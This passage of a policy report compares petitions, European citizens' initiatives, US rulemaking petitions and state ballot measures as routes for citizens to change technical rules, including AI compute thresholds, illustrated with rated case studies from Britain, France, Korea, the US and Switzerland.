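| Proposal | Author and date | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act | A forum user, November 2025 | A pollution tax on data centres, and a legal cap to stop the most powerful AI from "recursive, uncontrolled learning" |
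| Reclaim the Future | Alessio Ballarin, March 2026 | Public bodies to govern AI in each sector, non-profit open-source AI, a fund for displaced workers and shorter working hours |
| Amendments to the AI Act | João Simas, by March 2026 | Safeguards for AI in legal and judicial settings |
| Sovereign-control certification | Nikitas Bastas, June 2026 | An optional new component in the EU's cybersecurity certification for critical digital services |

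Ballarin's experience shows how far such ideas are from registration. In March he had a German and an Italian partner and needed people from five more countries. In August he wrote that he still lacked seven organisers. His post had 1,768 views and six votes. In the comments on *Reclaim the Future*, Ballarin (2026) explains that he would supplement the AI Act with new legislation, without amending it, based on the EU's powers over the internal market and social policy. Simas, a law student, preferred a narrow text tied to the AI Act, partly to reduce the risk that the Commission would register only some of it. Simas's approach suits technical rules better, since a request to amend a named article gives the Commission less room to reply about something else.

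*Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act* (ECI Forum User, 2025) is the closest of these proposals to a demand about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It is far from ready, because it does not define recursive learning or specify who would measure it or which models the cap on it would cover. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so a strict reading would ban current practice across the industry, while a loose one might ban nothing. The post also combines the cap with a tax, which normally needs unanimity among national governments, and with limits on AI in schools, where the EU has little power to legislate. An organiser who wanted only the cap would do better to drop the other demands and define the cap in terms that regulators can test.

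A pause in frontier development came up only in the comments on Ballarin's post, where one reader suggested stopping for perhaps six months to develop safety procedures. Ballarin replied that the idea was "controversial but not naive" and called for mandatory audits before companies deploy AI, but his published list of demands includes neither the pause nor the audits.

None of the registered initiatives described here asks the Commission to change a compute threshold, a safety duty for model developers or the code of practice. The initiative on sovereign AI governance might touch on these rules, though its title doesn't suggest it. A campaign on frontier AI would lack the kind of concrete grievance that helped Scott, whose followers had lost games they had paid for. It is much harder to show people what they lose when a compute threshold stays at 10^25.

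## National petitions to parliaments and regulators

A campaign that cannot collect a million signatures across seven countries can petition a national parliament, often with far fewer. In Britain, a petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a written answer from the government. People can also petition some regulators directly, and in the United States a federal agency has to answer even a petition with one signature.

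### How British petitions work

According to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, a British citizen or UK resident writes a petition on the official website and finds five supporters, and officials check it against published rules before anyone else can sign. It stays open for six months. The government responds if it gets 10,000 signatures, and at 100,000 the Petitions Committee considers it for a debate and almost always grants one. The committee, which has up to 11 backbench MPs from government and opposition parties, can also press the government to act or ask another parliamentary committee to look into the subject, but it cannot change a law.

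MPs usually hold these debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, *Video Games*, 2025). Signatures can therefore guarantee at most a written reply and a debate that ends without a decision, which is level 1 on the outcome scale.

The rules on content make it harder to target a technical rule. A petition must ask for a specific action for which the government or the House of Commons is directly responsible, and officials reject petitions about something an independent organisation has done. Independent regulators write many of Britain's technical rules. The communications regulator Ofcom, for example, writes the codes of practice that tell websites how to comply with the Online Safety Act 2023. Officials might reject a petition against one measure in an Ofcom code, although the petitioner could argue against rejection because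 the codes go to the government and Parliament before they take effect. A petition to repeal the whole Act avoids this problem, which gives people a reason to ask for more than they need.

### Three British petitions on digital rules

| Petition | Signatures | Government's written reply | Debate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the Online Safety Act | 550,137 | No plans to repeal it | 15 December 2025 | 1 |
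| Do not introduce digital ID cards | 2,984,193 | A digital ID will go ahead | 8 December 2025 | 2 |
| Stop publishers from disabling video games they have sold | 189,887 | No plans to change consumer law | 3 November 2025 | 1 |

The first petition's signatories asked for repeal of the Online Safety Act and a more proportionate law, but their complaint was narrower. According to UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, they objected that the Act covered small hobby forums, on subjects such as trains or hamsters, which could not afford to comply and were shutting down. The government replied in July 2025 that it could not simply exempt small sites, because some small forums encourage suicide or self-harm. It said that low-risk sites need only basic measures, such as a complaints tool and clear terms of use, and that Ofcom had promised a "sensible approach" to enforcement against them.

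Ofcom's chief executive had made that promise in a letter on 8 July, almost three weeks before the government's reply. The promise gave small sites some reassurance but changed no rule. A petition to exempt forums below a certain size and risk level would have been harder to dismiss, because the government would have had to explain why no such threshold could work. According to Westminster Brief's text, one speaker in the debate pointed out that Parliament could amend or repeal each part of the Act separately.

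The video games petition, UK Parliament's *Prohibit publishers irrevocably disabling video games they have already sold*, was the British counterpart of the European initiative Stop Destroying Videogames. In its reply on the petition page, the government relied on existing consumer law, as the Commission had. But it went further by saying that if sellers lead buyers to believe a game will stay playable indefinitely, the law may require that people can still play it, for example offline. Heise's *Stop Killing Games* reported after the debate that the government saw room for improvement but still refused to change the law.

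### Did the petition stop digital ID?

In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital identity document that everyone would need to prove their right to work. The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards* gathered almost three million signatures, about 4 percent of the population. The government replied on 2 October that it would go ahead, but the petitioners eventually got what they wanted.

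In January 2026 the government said that employers would also accept other digital proof, such as biometric passports. The checks would stay digital and mandatory, as Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) points out, so headlines about scrapping compulsory checks overstated the change. Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer and dropped the scheme in July 2026.

Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) says that Starmer's retreat in January followed "a public backlash". The petition was the most visible sign of that backlash, so it probably contributed. The case that it influenced Burnham's final decision to drop the scheme is weaker. *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* (Dunlop and Rutter, 2026) blames a rushed and secretive policy process with no budget, and does not mention the petition. Burnham had also criticised the plan within days of its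 announcement. He had worked on an earlier identity card scheme as a junior minister and expected the new one to waste time as that one had. His spokesperson said the money and effort would go to priorities such as the cost of living.

The outcome is hard to rate because the petitioners' demand was met in full, but only by a policy decision that a later government can reverse without changing any law. Level 2 is the closest fit, although it understates how much the petitioners gained.

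The petition also had an advantage because it asked the government not to do something. Between June 2017 and November 2019, 460 petitions on the British site reached 10,000 signatures. By the end of 2022, about 52 percent of the 33 that defended an existing policy had succeeded, compared with about 19 percent of the 427 that asked for a change. Among those 427, petitions with more than 100,000 signatures did slightly worse than smaller ones.

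These figures count every demand that was met, whether or not the petition contributed. In some cases, the government may already have been planning what the petitioners wanted. Leston Bandeira (2019), in *Parliamentary petitions and public engagement*, concluded that only a very small number of petitions lead to specific action. Leston Bandeira thinks their main effect is to engage the public with Parliament.

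### The French petition against the Duplomb law

In July 2025 the French parliament passed a law, named after Senator Laurent Duplomb, to ease the rules on farmers. Article 2 allowed exemptions from France's ban on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. The exemptions were meant for one of these, acetamiprid. The dispute was over a technical rule about which chemicals farmers could use and under what conditions.

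The Duplomb law passed on 8 July. Two days later Éléonore Pattery, a 23-year-old student, filed a petition against it on the website of the National Assembly, the lower house. It had 500,000 signatures after nine days and two million by 28 July, and it closed with 2,131,368 (Clavaud and Gariazzo, 2026, *Pétition contre la loi Duplomb*). Environmental groups, doctors, beekeepers and patients' associations had campaigned against the bill for months without attracting much public attention. Clavaud and Gariazzo attribute the petition's success partly to its focus on health and to Pattery being an outsider. They also note that signatories had to use an official login, which made the total more credible.

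Under the Assembly's rules, 500,000 signatures from at least 30 départements or overseas territories make a petition eligible for a debate in the full chamber. The Conference of Presidents, which sets the agenda, decides whether to hold one, and nobody can appeal. The rules do not provide for a vote afterwards. No earlier petition had reached that stage, according to an Assemblée nationale committee record.

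On 7 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, struck out the provision on acetamiprid. President Emmanuel Macron signed the rest of the law a few days later. The petition is unlikely to have caused the Council's decision, because opposition members of parliament had referred the law to the Council on 11, 15 and 18 July, before the petition reached 500,000 signatures. The first referral came only a day after Pattery filed the petition.

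The Council also had a legal reason for its decision. In 2020 it had accepted a temporary exemption for sugar beet, but this time it found the exemption too broad, as a committee report of the Assemblée nationale explains. It based its decision on the constitutional right to a healthy environment, according to LDH's *Censure de la loi Duplomb* (2025), a statement by a French human rights group that saw the ruling as a vindication of the campaign. The judges knew how unpopular the law was, and this may have influenced them, but the legal reason could explain the decision on its own.

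| | What it did |
|---|---|
| The petition | Led to a committee report and a debate in the full Assembly, without a vote; made it politically harder to authorise acetamiprid again |
| The Constitutional Council | Removed the exemption from the law before it took effect |

The debate took place on 11 February 2026, six months after the provision was removed (recording in Assemblée nationale, 2026). It still mattered because supporters of the bill had used a procedural motion to send it to a joint committee without a full discussion in the Assembly, and the petition gave members the debate they had missed. The Council had also objected to the breadth of the exemption, which left Parliament free to try a narrower one.

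Duplomb tried again with a bill to allow acetamiprid and a second insecticide, flupyradifurone. The government's spokesperson said that nobody could act as if two million people had not signed a petition, according to a question recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Pesticides*. Opponents tabled their own bill, which the petition had made possible, according to the Assemblée nationale's report on it. These are signs that the petition influenced the politics of the next law, though not the law that its signatories wanted repealed. The overall result was level 3 because the Council removed a binding provision and left the rest of the law in place, but the petition's own result was level 1.

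### Petitions about AI

South Korea offers the clearest case of a petition to a parliament on AI. The government planned to introduce AI textbooks that adapt lessons to each pupil in schools from March 2025, starting with subjects such as mathematics and English. In 2024 more than 50,000 people, many of them parents worried about screen time, signed a petition on the National Assembly's website to postpone the plan. A petition that gets 50,000 signatures within 30 days goes to the responsible committee, which does not have to act on it.

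That December the Assembly voted to reclassify the products from textbooks to supplementary material, which schools are free to ignore. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, and the education ministry made the textbooks optional for the first year. After a change of president, the Assembly passed a similar bill in August 2025. This is level 3 because the law let schools decide and did not postpone the products. The petition was one of several pressures, as teachers' unions also opposed the textbooks, and so did the party that held a majority in the Assembly and then won the presidency.

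The Korean law settled whether schools must buy a product, but it set no requirements for the AI models inside it, such as a test or a limit on training. The best-known petitions about such requirements were open letters that no institution had to answer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter attracted a great deal of attention and was at level 0.

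The EU treaties let any citizen or resident petition the European Parliament, alone or with others, on a subject within the EU's fields of activity that affects them directly. The Parliament's Committee on Petitions receives well over a thousand petitions a year. It can ask the Commission for an explanation, hold a hearing or pass the petition to another committee, but it cannot propose a law. Someone who objects to the 10^25 FLOP threshold could use a petition to get the Commission to explain the number in writing. A successful European Citizens' Initiative guarantees about as much, but it requires a million signatures and attracts more publicity.

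### Petitioning a regulator

In the United States, a petition for rulemaking goes directly to the agency that writes the rule. Federal law does not specify what a petition must contain, so agencies set the requirements in their own regulations. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) requires the petitioner's name and address, the specific regulation at issue, and the factual and legal grounds for changing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires the exact wording of the proposed rule, and the petitioner must certify that the petition includes any unfavourable information they know of.

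A petitioner can sue if an agency refuses a petition or fails to respond, and a judge can order the agency to decide if it has delayed unreasonably. Granting a petition only starts the ordinary rulemaking procedure, and the agency may still change its mind.

American judges review refusals leniently, much as the EU courts do with the Commission's replies to initiatives. But while the Commission may turn down an initiative because it prefers a different policy, an American agency has to give a reason that fits the statute it is applying, as the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, its 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases from new vehicles.

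The petitioners, the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other organisations, had relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In its refusal, the agency said that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and that doing so would be unwise even if it had, partly because this could weaken the president's position in climate negotiations.

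The Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Act, so the agency had the power to regulate them. The agency's policy reasons for refusing were irrelevant because the Act required a scientific judgment. The agency could refuse only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding.

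This left the agency little room to refuse, since it could hardly deny the science. In December 2009 it found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and in spring 2010 it adopted the first limits for cars. The petitioners had reached level 4 after ten and a half years, but their gain lasted less than sixteen years. In February 2026 the agency rescinded the finding and the vehicle standards, and opponents sued.

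### How often regulators agree

The best measurements of how often petitions succeed concern the FDA, and they are discouraging. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) found that the agency refused 92 percent of petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed the approval of a cheaper generic drug.

But that figure is weak evidence about petitions from ordinary citizens. Brand-name drug makers filed most of these petitions, and Carrier and Minniti argue that many were attempts to hold off competitors. The FDA had good reason to refuse them. The study is better evidence of who uses the procedure. Companies have the lawyers and the data, and they benefit even from a petition that only causes delay.

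Some petitions by scientists and public-interest groups have succeeded completely, including on numerical limits. The table compares three of them with a petition on AI. The three were chosen to show how the procedure works, so they can't be used to estimate how often petitions succeed.

| Petition | Filed | Final decision | Time taken | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit greenhouse gases from new cars | October 1999 | Spring 2010 | 10.5 years | 4 |
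| Lower the limits for lead in household dust | August 2009 | Summer 2019 | 10 years | 4 |
| Ban artificial trans fat in food | August 2009 | June 2015 | 6 years | 4 |
| Apply election rules to AI deepfakes | May 2023 | September 2024 | 1 year 4 months | 2 |

The petition on lead dust is the closest parallel to a campaign about a compute threshold, because the petitioners named the number they wanted. American rules treated dust as hazardous at 40 micrograms of lead per square foot on floors and 250 on window sills. The Sierra Club and other groups asked the EPA to lower these limits to 10 or less and 100 or less. The agency granted the petition within months but set no date for acting and did nothing for years. In December 2017 a federal appeals court ordered it to propose a rule within 90 days. In 2019 the agency adopted limits of 10 and 100, whereas no European initiative has changed a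 numerical limit in this way.

The petitioners also asked for a stricter definition of lead-based paint, but the agency did not change it. Their request for new dust limits succeeded because doctors had strong evidence that lead dust harmed children at levels below the old limits, and because a statute already made the agency responsible for setting them. The lawsuit then forced the agency to act.

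The trans fat petition came from one man, Fred Kummerow, a University of Illinois biochemist who had studied these fats for decades. He was 94 when he asked the FDA to ban them. After four years without a useful response, he sued in August 2013. Three months later the agency announced its preliminary view that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer generally recognised as safe, and it confirmed this in June 2015. Kummerow was not the only cause of the decision, since a consumer group had petitioned on the same subject in 2004 and the medical evidence had been building up since the 1990s, but his lawsuit very probably affected the timing.

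### Public Citizen and election deepfakes

In May 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, petitioned the FEC about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Federal law forbids candidates and their agents to fraudulently misrepresent themselves as acting for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate. Public Citizen asked the FEC to state in its regulations that this ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertising, such as a deepfake of an opponent saying something they never said.

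The FEC has six seats, at most three of which can go to one party, and it needs four votes to act. In June 2023 the commissioners split three to three on whether to ask for public comment, partly because some doubted that the statute gave them the power, and the petition failed. Public Citizen filed a new version in July with a fuller legal argument, and in August the commissioners agreed unanimously to open it for comment. They received more than 2,000 comments.

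In September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, the FEC announced that it would not write a regulation. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads a statute but does not have the force of a regulation. The FEC interprets the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation as applying to AI as it does to any other means of deception, and will judge cases one by one.

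Public Citizen thus got the clarification it wanted in a weaker form, which is level 2. No regulation under the part of the statute it relied on could have covered deepfakes by independent groups or anonymous users, because that part applies only to candidates and their agents. Only Congress can change that. The FEC also cannot adopt a rule on any subject without a quorum, which it lost in May 2025.

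In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group, petitioned the Federal Trade Commission for rules on the commercial use of AI. The agency began a broad inquiry into commercial surveillance and automated decisions in August 2022, but the inquiry led to no rule.

### What a petitioner needs

A petition to a regulator can affect a technical rule because it goes to the people who set the numbers in the rule and can change them. It proposes specific text and obliges them to address the evidence for it. A petition to a parliament usually produces a minister's statement of existing policy, and the minister may have no direct control over those numbers.

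Petitioning an agency takes expertise. A petitioner has to find the statute that gives the agency its power and the exact regulation to change, then supply evidence that would survive a lawsuit from the industry. The legal part became harder in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that stretches its powers to please a petitioner is now more likely to lose in court. Evidence is also a problem for a rule about dangerous AI capabilities, because developers hold most of the relevant test results and a petitioner cannot make them publish any.

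Petitioners who want to sue over a refusal also need standing, which means they must show a concrete injury that the agency's failure to act causes and that a court could help remedy. The Supreme Court split five to four on standing in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The majority accepted that Massachusetts was losing coastline to rising seas and that a state deserved special consideration, while the four dissenters thought none of the petitioners had standing.

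Someone who fears that a future AI model will cause a catastrophe would find it much harder to show an injury, because courts require harm that has happened or is about to happen. A developer that has to pay for safety tests can point to its costs immediately. Companies that think a rule is too strict can therefore enforce the same procedure more easily than citizens who think it is too weak. Citizens could reduce this disadvantage by persuading a state government to join them, as the climate petitioners did.

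## Ballot measures that write technical rules into law

In 24 American states, citizens can write a law and put it to a popular vote even if no regulator or legislature agrees. A winning campaign almost automatically reaches level 4 on the outcome scale, because voters approve the text the campaign demanded. It is less certain how much of a technical requirement will remain after lawmakers, regulators and judges have dealt with it.

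### From a draft to a lawsuit

The procedure differs between states. In California, proponents send the full text of their proposed law and $2,000 to the state's attorney general. The public can comment for 30 days and the proponents can make changes, but no official has to approve the substance. After that the text can't be changed, so a wrong number or a careless definition stays in.

The attorney general writes the official title and a summary of up to 100 words, which appear on the signature forms. Proponents often dislike the wording, and attorneys general are elected politicians with views of their own. Few voters read the full text of a technical measure, so the title and summary matter a great deal.

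Proponents then have 180 days to collect signatures. A statute needed 546,651 signatures to get on the 2026 ballot, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. The state had to finish verifying signatures by 25 June 2026, and it advised campaigns to finish collecting them by 17 April, or by 12 January if officials had to check every signature instead of a sample.

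In California, once a campaign has a quarter of its signatures, the legislature holds a public hearing on the measure. Legislators cannot change the text, but the proponents can withdraw it until late June, so the two sides have a reason to bargain. Massachusetts builds this bargaining into its procedure. The legislature receives the proposal first, and if it does not pass the proposal by early May, the proponents must collect a second, smaller batch of signatures to reach the ballot.

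In most states, a ballot measure passes with a simple majority of votes, but opponents can then sue. Judges are reluctant to rule on a measure's content before the vote, so campaigns can spend millions on a law that a court later strikes down. The law may violate the state constitution, for example by covering more than one subject, or federal law may pre-empt it.

### What it costs and how often it succeeds

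The average California initiative campaign cost nearly $8.5 million in 2024, or $15.08 per required signature, by Ballotpedia's count. The total evidently covers only the signature drive, since dividing it by the cost per signature gives about 564,000 signatures, close to the minimum for a statute.

Campaigns also pay for advertising. Ballotpedia's *California 2024 ballot propositions* lists 54.4 million dollars raised for Proposition 35, on a tax that pays for health care, and nothing raised against it. Supporters of Proposition 34, on how some health-care providers spend drug revenue, raised 44.8 million dollars to their opponents' 16.5 million and won with 50.9 percent of the vote. Organizers of successful European initiatives declare far less funding.

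Since 1904, American voters have approved roughly four in ten of the initiatives that reached a statewide ballot. Most initiatives never reach one. In California, about one in five of the initiatives cleared for signature collection since 1912 has qualified for the ballot, and voters have approved about a third of those, so roughly one in fifteen became law. European Citizens' Initiatives succeed more often, but successful ones receive only a reply. In 2024 California's voters approved three of the five initiatives on the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures*.

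### Massachusetts: a platform that did not exist

Many modern cars send data about their condition wirelessly to the manufacturer, a technology called telematics. Independent garages wanted that data too. Massachusetts voters approved a right-to-repair measure in 2012 with nearly 88 percent of the vote, but the law the legislature based on it in 2013 exempted telematics.

Question 1 of 2020 was meant to close the gap. It required carmakers to fit every new car that uses telematics with a standardised open platform, starting with model year 2022. Owners would be able to read mechanical data on their phones and let independent garages read it and send commands to the car. Manufacturers could no longer require their own authorisation for access to a car's diagnostic system. Any authorisation system had to be standard across all makes and run by a body unconnected to the manufacturers.

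The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Summary of Question 1* records 2,599,182 votes in favour (75 percent) and 867,674 against. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 1, "Right to Repair Law" Vehicle Data Access Requirement Initiative* shows that the yes side raised 24.9 million dollars, mostly from companies and associations that sell car parts, and the no side raised 26.6 million, mostly from General Motors, Toyota, Ford, Honda and Nissan.

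The measure had a serious technical flaw. It depended on a platform and an independent body that did not exist, and its text created neither. American manufacturers can start selling a model year's cars in January of the previous calendar year, so the first 2022 models could have gone on sale about two months after the vote.

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued within weeks. Federal law overrides a state law if companies cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The association made both arguments, citing the federal vehicle safety law. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the measure while the case was pending, and that agreement lasted until June 2023.

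That month the federal regulator of car safety sided with the carmakers. NHTSA (2023) told 22 manufacturers that federal law pre-empted the state law, because anyone able to send commands to cars remotely could interfere with steering, acceleration or braking, possibly in many cars at once. But in a second letter, on 22 August, NHTSA accepted the attorney general's suggestion that garages could reach a car's data only from close by, for example over Bluetooth. An attacker could not then easily target thousands of cars, and federal law would allow this. The regulator added that the platform was "not immediately available" and that carmakers might need a reasonable time to build it.

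Officials found a workable version of the rule through letters nearly three years after the vote. Some campaigners saw the second letter as a reversal, but the regulator still objected to long-range access.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the suit. The judge found that the association had no standing to sue on behalf of all manufacturers and had not proved that the state law obstructed federal policy, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). The association appealed. It also warned that carmakers might stop selling certain vehicles in the state, according to WBUR's *Mass. judge dismisses final 'right to repair' law challenges* (2025).

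The appeal depends on the attorney general's awkward argument that carmakers can obey both laws by switching telematics off, as two manufacturers have done. The association replies that a company has no real way to comply if its only option is to leave the market, and in cases about medicines the Supreme Court has rejected the view that leaving the market counts as complying. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that at the February 2026 hearing one judge called the association's argument a very good point and said she was "troubled". NHTSA's August letter does not help the state either, since it warned that disabling telematics would harm drivers and emergency services.

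The First Circuit judges hearing the automotive right-to-repair case suggested mediation. The attorney general declined, partly because the office has no power to amend a statute. Bigelow and Wilson (2026) report in *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* that the court had not ruled by late August.

Drivers have so far gained little from the measure, and some are worse off. Subaru's *STARLINK Telematics Service Availability in Massachusetts* (2021) tells dealers that state residents cannot subscribe to the company's safety and security services for cars from model year 2022 onwards. In *Closing Shop* (November 2026), the repair advocates Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly wrote that manufacturers still do not give independent shops the wireless data that dealers use to book repairs. They campaign for such access, so they have a reason to stress the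 failures, but the carmakers also state in court filings that no common platform exists. The measure is rated level 4 because its text is law, but it is the weakest level 4 case in the report.

### California: an agency that writes the rules

In 2018, Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough signatures for a California privacy initiative, then withdrew it in exchange for the legislature passing a privacy law. He later feared that business lobbyists would weaken that law, so he wrote Proposition 24, which 56.2 percent of voters approved in November 2020.

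Proposition 24 gave Californians more rights over their data and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce them, with a five-member board and at least $10 million a year. It left the regulation of companies' automated decisions to the agency, directing it to write rules that let people find out about these decisions and opt out of them.

The measure set a deadline of July 2022 for the agency's regulations, but the board didn't begin the formal procedure for those on automated decisions until November 2024. The state approved the final text in September 2025, and companies must comply from January 2027, more than six years after the vote. Under the rules, a company that lets software replace human judgement on matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care must tell people beforehand. It must also explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people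 opt out.

The draft had gone further, also covering software that played a large part in a human's decision and some profiling for advertising. The agency narrowed it after business groups, some legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected. Mactaggart, whose initiative had left these details to the agency, had by then joined its board, and he voted against starting the formal procedure because he thought the draft too broad.

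Voters got the agency and the powers in the measure's text, so this is level 4. They had not asked for any particular rule on automated decisions, and nobody knows whether most of them would prefer the final version or the draft.

### Rejecting a law on risk scores

In August 2018 California's legislature voted to replace cash bail, the money defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial, with risk assessments. These use factors such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most people rated low-risk would have been released, and those rated high-risk would have stayed in jail until a hearing.

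The bail industry paid for a signature drive that forced a referendum and suspended the law before it took effect. In November 2020, 56.4 percent of voters rejected the law by voting no on Proposition 25.

Bail companies urged a no vote to stay in business, while Human Rights Watch and other critics of the risk scores did so because they feared that the underlying data would carry racial bias from past policing into new decisions. Voters could only accept or reject the whole law, so the result does not show what Californians thought about the scores.

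The industry got exactly what it asked for, which is level 4. Critics of the algorithms got much less, because many counties already used risk assessments alongside cash bail and were free to continue.

### Switzerland: a technical rule in the constitution

At the federal level, Swiss citizens can propose constitutional amendments but not ordinary laws. An amendment needs 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months, then a majority of both voters and cantons, the country's states. A campaign for a farming rule therefore has to put it in the constitution.

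On 27 November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters and every canton approved a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops and farm animals, against the advice of the government and parliament. It applied only to farming, so scientists could still run field trials and shops could still import approved modified food.

The constitutional ban expired in November 2010, but Parliament had already extended it by ordinary law. Parliament has renewed it several times since, most recently until the end of 2030. A government-funded research programme on the risks and benefits of the crops reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, partly because farmers valued a reputation for produce free of genetic modification. The campaign reached level 4, and the rule has lasted more than four times as long as its supporters asked for.

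### Fixing the rule or creating a body to set it

| Measure | Result | What voters decided | What was left by late 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Question 1, 2020 | 75.0% yes | An open data platform in all new cars with telematics | The text is in force; no common platform; appeal undecided in August | 4 |
| California Proposition 24, 2020 | 56.2% yes | New privacy rights and an agency to write rules | Agency and powers intact; rules on automated decisions narrower than the draft | 4 |
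| California Proposition 25, 2020 | 56.4% no | To reject a law replacing cash bail with risk assessment | The law is gone; counties may still use the scores | 4 |
| Swiss moratorium, 2005 | 55.7% yes | A five-year ban on growing modified crops | Extended by parliament to 2030 | 4 |

The table contains only campaigns that won, so its uniform ratings are weak evidence about ballot measures in general. An initiative that voters reject is at level 1, because the vote is a formal answer, and one that fails to qualify for the ballot is at level 0.

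Massachusetts and Switzerland both wrote the requirement itself into the ballot measure, with very different results. The Swiss ban was easy to obey because farmers only had to carry on as before. The Massachusetts rule depended on a shared system that rival companies would have had to build, overseen by a body that nobody had set up.

Fixed numbers can work when companies already know how to meet them. In 2008 Californians voted that hens, calves and breeding pigs must have room to turn around and stretch their limbs, but farmers and officials interpreted this standard differently. Correcting the vague standard took ten years and a second initiative, Proposition 12, which passed in 2018 with 62.7 percent of the vote and set exact figures, including 24 square feet for each breeding pig. Pork producers challenged the measure in the Supreme Court and lost in 2023.

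Maine added the missing body after its vote. In 2023 its voters approved a law similar to the Massachusetts one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued in its *Complaint* that the "independent entity" on which compliance depended did not exist. In January 2026 the governor vetoed a bill that would have substantially changed the voters' text. In April she signed a milder one, which created a commission to oversee the law and extended the deadline for the platform to September 2027. Bigelow and Wilson say that it left the duty to share data largely intact. The carmakers are continuing their lawsuit, so it is too early to call the new law a success.

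An agency takes years to write rules, and the companies that lost the vote get another chance to lobby. But Proposition 24 never required anything technically impossible, and the agency could correct its draft rules before they became binding.

Suppose our organisers moved to California and wanted to put a threshold of 10^24 FLOP into state law. This would be more like setting the minimum space for a pig than requiring the car platform, because developers can already count their training compute. Unlike the space a pig needs, though, the right threshold changes as training methods improve. The organisers would do best to set a starting figure in the measure, so that the rule applied at once, and give an agency the power to change it.

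### Can lawmakers update what voters passed?

Critics object that ballot measures are hard to correct once passed. California has the strictest rule, since its legislature cannot change a voter-approved statute without another popular vote unless the measure allows it. A number that was sensible on election day could stay in force for years after experts had abandoned it.

Defenders reply that drafters can solve this by including a clause that allows amendments, and most now do. Micheli (2026), in *Special Vote Thresholds for Amending Voter-Approved Ballot Measures*, finds that these clauses most commonly require a two-thirds vote and a change consistent with the measure's purpose. Drafters can choose a lower threshold. In late 2025, one California draft on children's use of chatbots allowed amendment by a simple majority, while a rival draft from OpenAI required two-thirds.

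Proposition 24 supports the defenders' argument. It lets a simple majority of legislators amend it if the change furthers its purpose. In 2024 they used this power to add data from people's brains and nerves to the categories that get extra protection, and to make clear that personal information inside an AI system still counts as personal information.

Both of those changes extended the law, but the clause makes cutting it back much harder. An older insurance initiative, Proposition 103 of 1988, let the legislature pass amendments by a two-thirds vote only if they furthered its purposes. The legislature used this power to exempt one kind of insurer from parts of the initiative. In 1995 the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it did not further those purposes.

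This would be a problem for a compute threshold. If better algorithms or cheaper chips meant that a threshold of 10^24 FLOP covered hundreds of harmless models, the legislature might want to raise it. A court would have to decide whether the increase updated the measure or weakened it, which would depend on how the organisers had described their purpose. "To regulate the most capable models" would allow the increase, but "to regulate every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP" probably would not.

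A legislature with unrestricted power to amend a technical rule may still not update it. In Massachusetts the legislature can change a voter-approved statute by a simple majority, and did so within about a year of the 2012 vote. It has not rewritten the 2020 requirement for a platform, although everyone involved has known since at least 2023 that the platform did not exist. Legislators may not want to be seen overruling 75 percent of voters, and they can leave the problem to the judges while a lawsuit is pending.

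The Swiss solution was an expiry date, which forced parliament to reconsider the rule every few years. This suits uncertain risks, but supporters have to win the argument again each time, without a popular vote to put pressure on parliament.

Amendment clauses therefore solve only part of the problem. They work best when the required majority is low, the stated purpose is broad and an official must review the number by a set date. Campaigners often want amendment to be harder, because a clause that lets legislators correct a mistake also lets lobbyists ask them for an exemption.

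### The votes on direct democracy in November 2026

State legislators have tried to make initiatives harder to pass. Voters considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 election cycle (Treisman, 2026, *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*), and several concerned the initiative process itself. Most proposals to restrict it lost clearly.

| State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, South Dakota | Require 60% for constitutional initiatives | Rejected |
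| Utah | Require 60% for some measures | Rejected |
| Idaho | Bar citizens' initiatives on drug policy | Rejected |
| California | Require two-thirds for local special taxes that citizens propose | Behind, but undecided on 6 November |
| Missouri | Make the initiative a fundamental right | Approved by 20 points |
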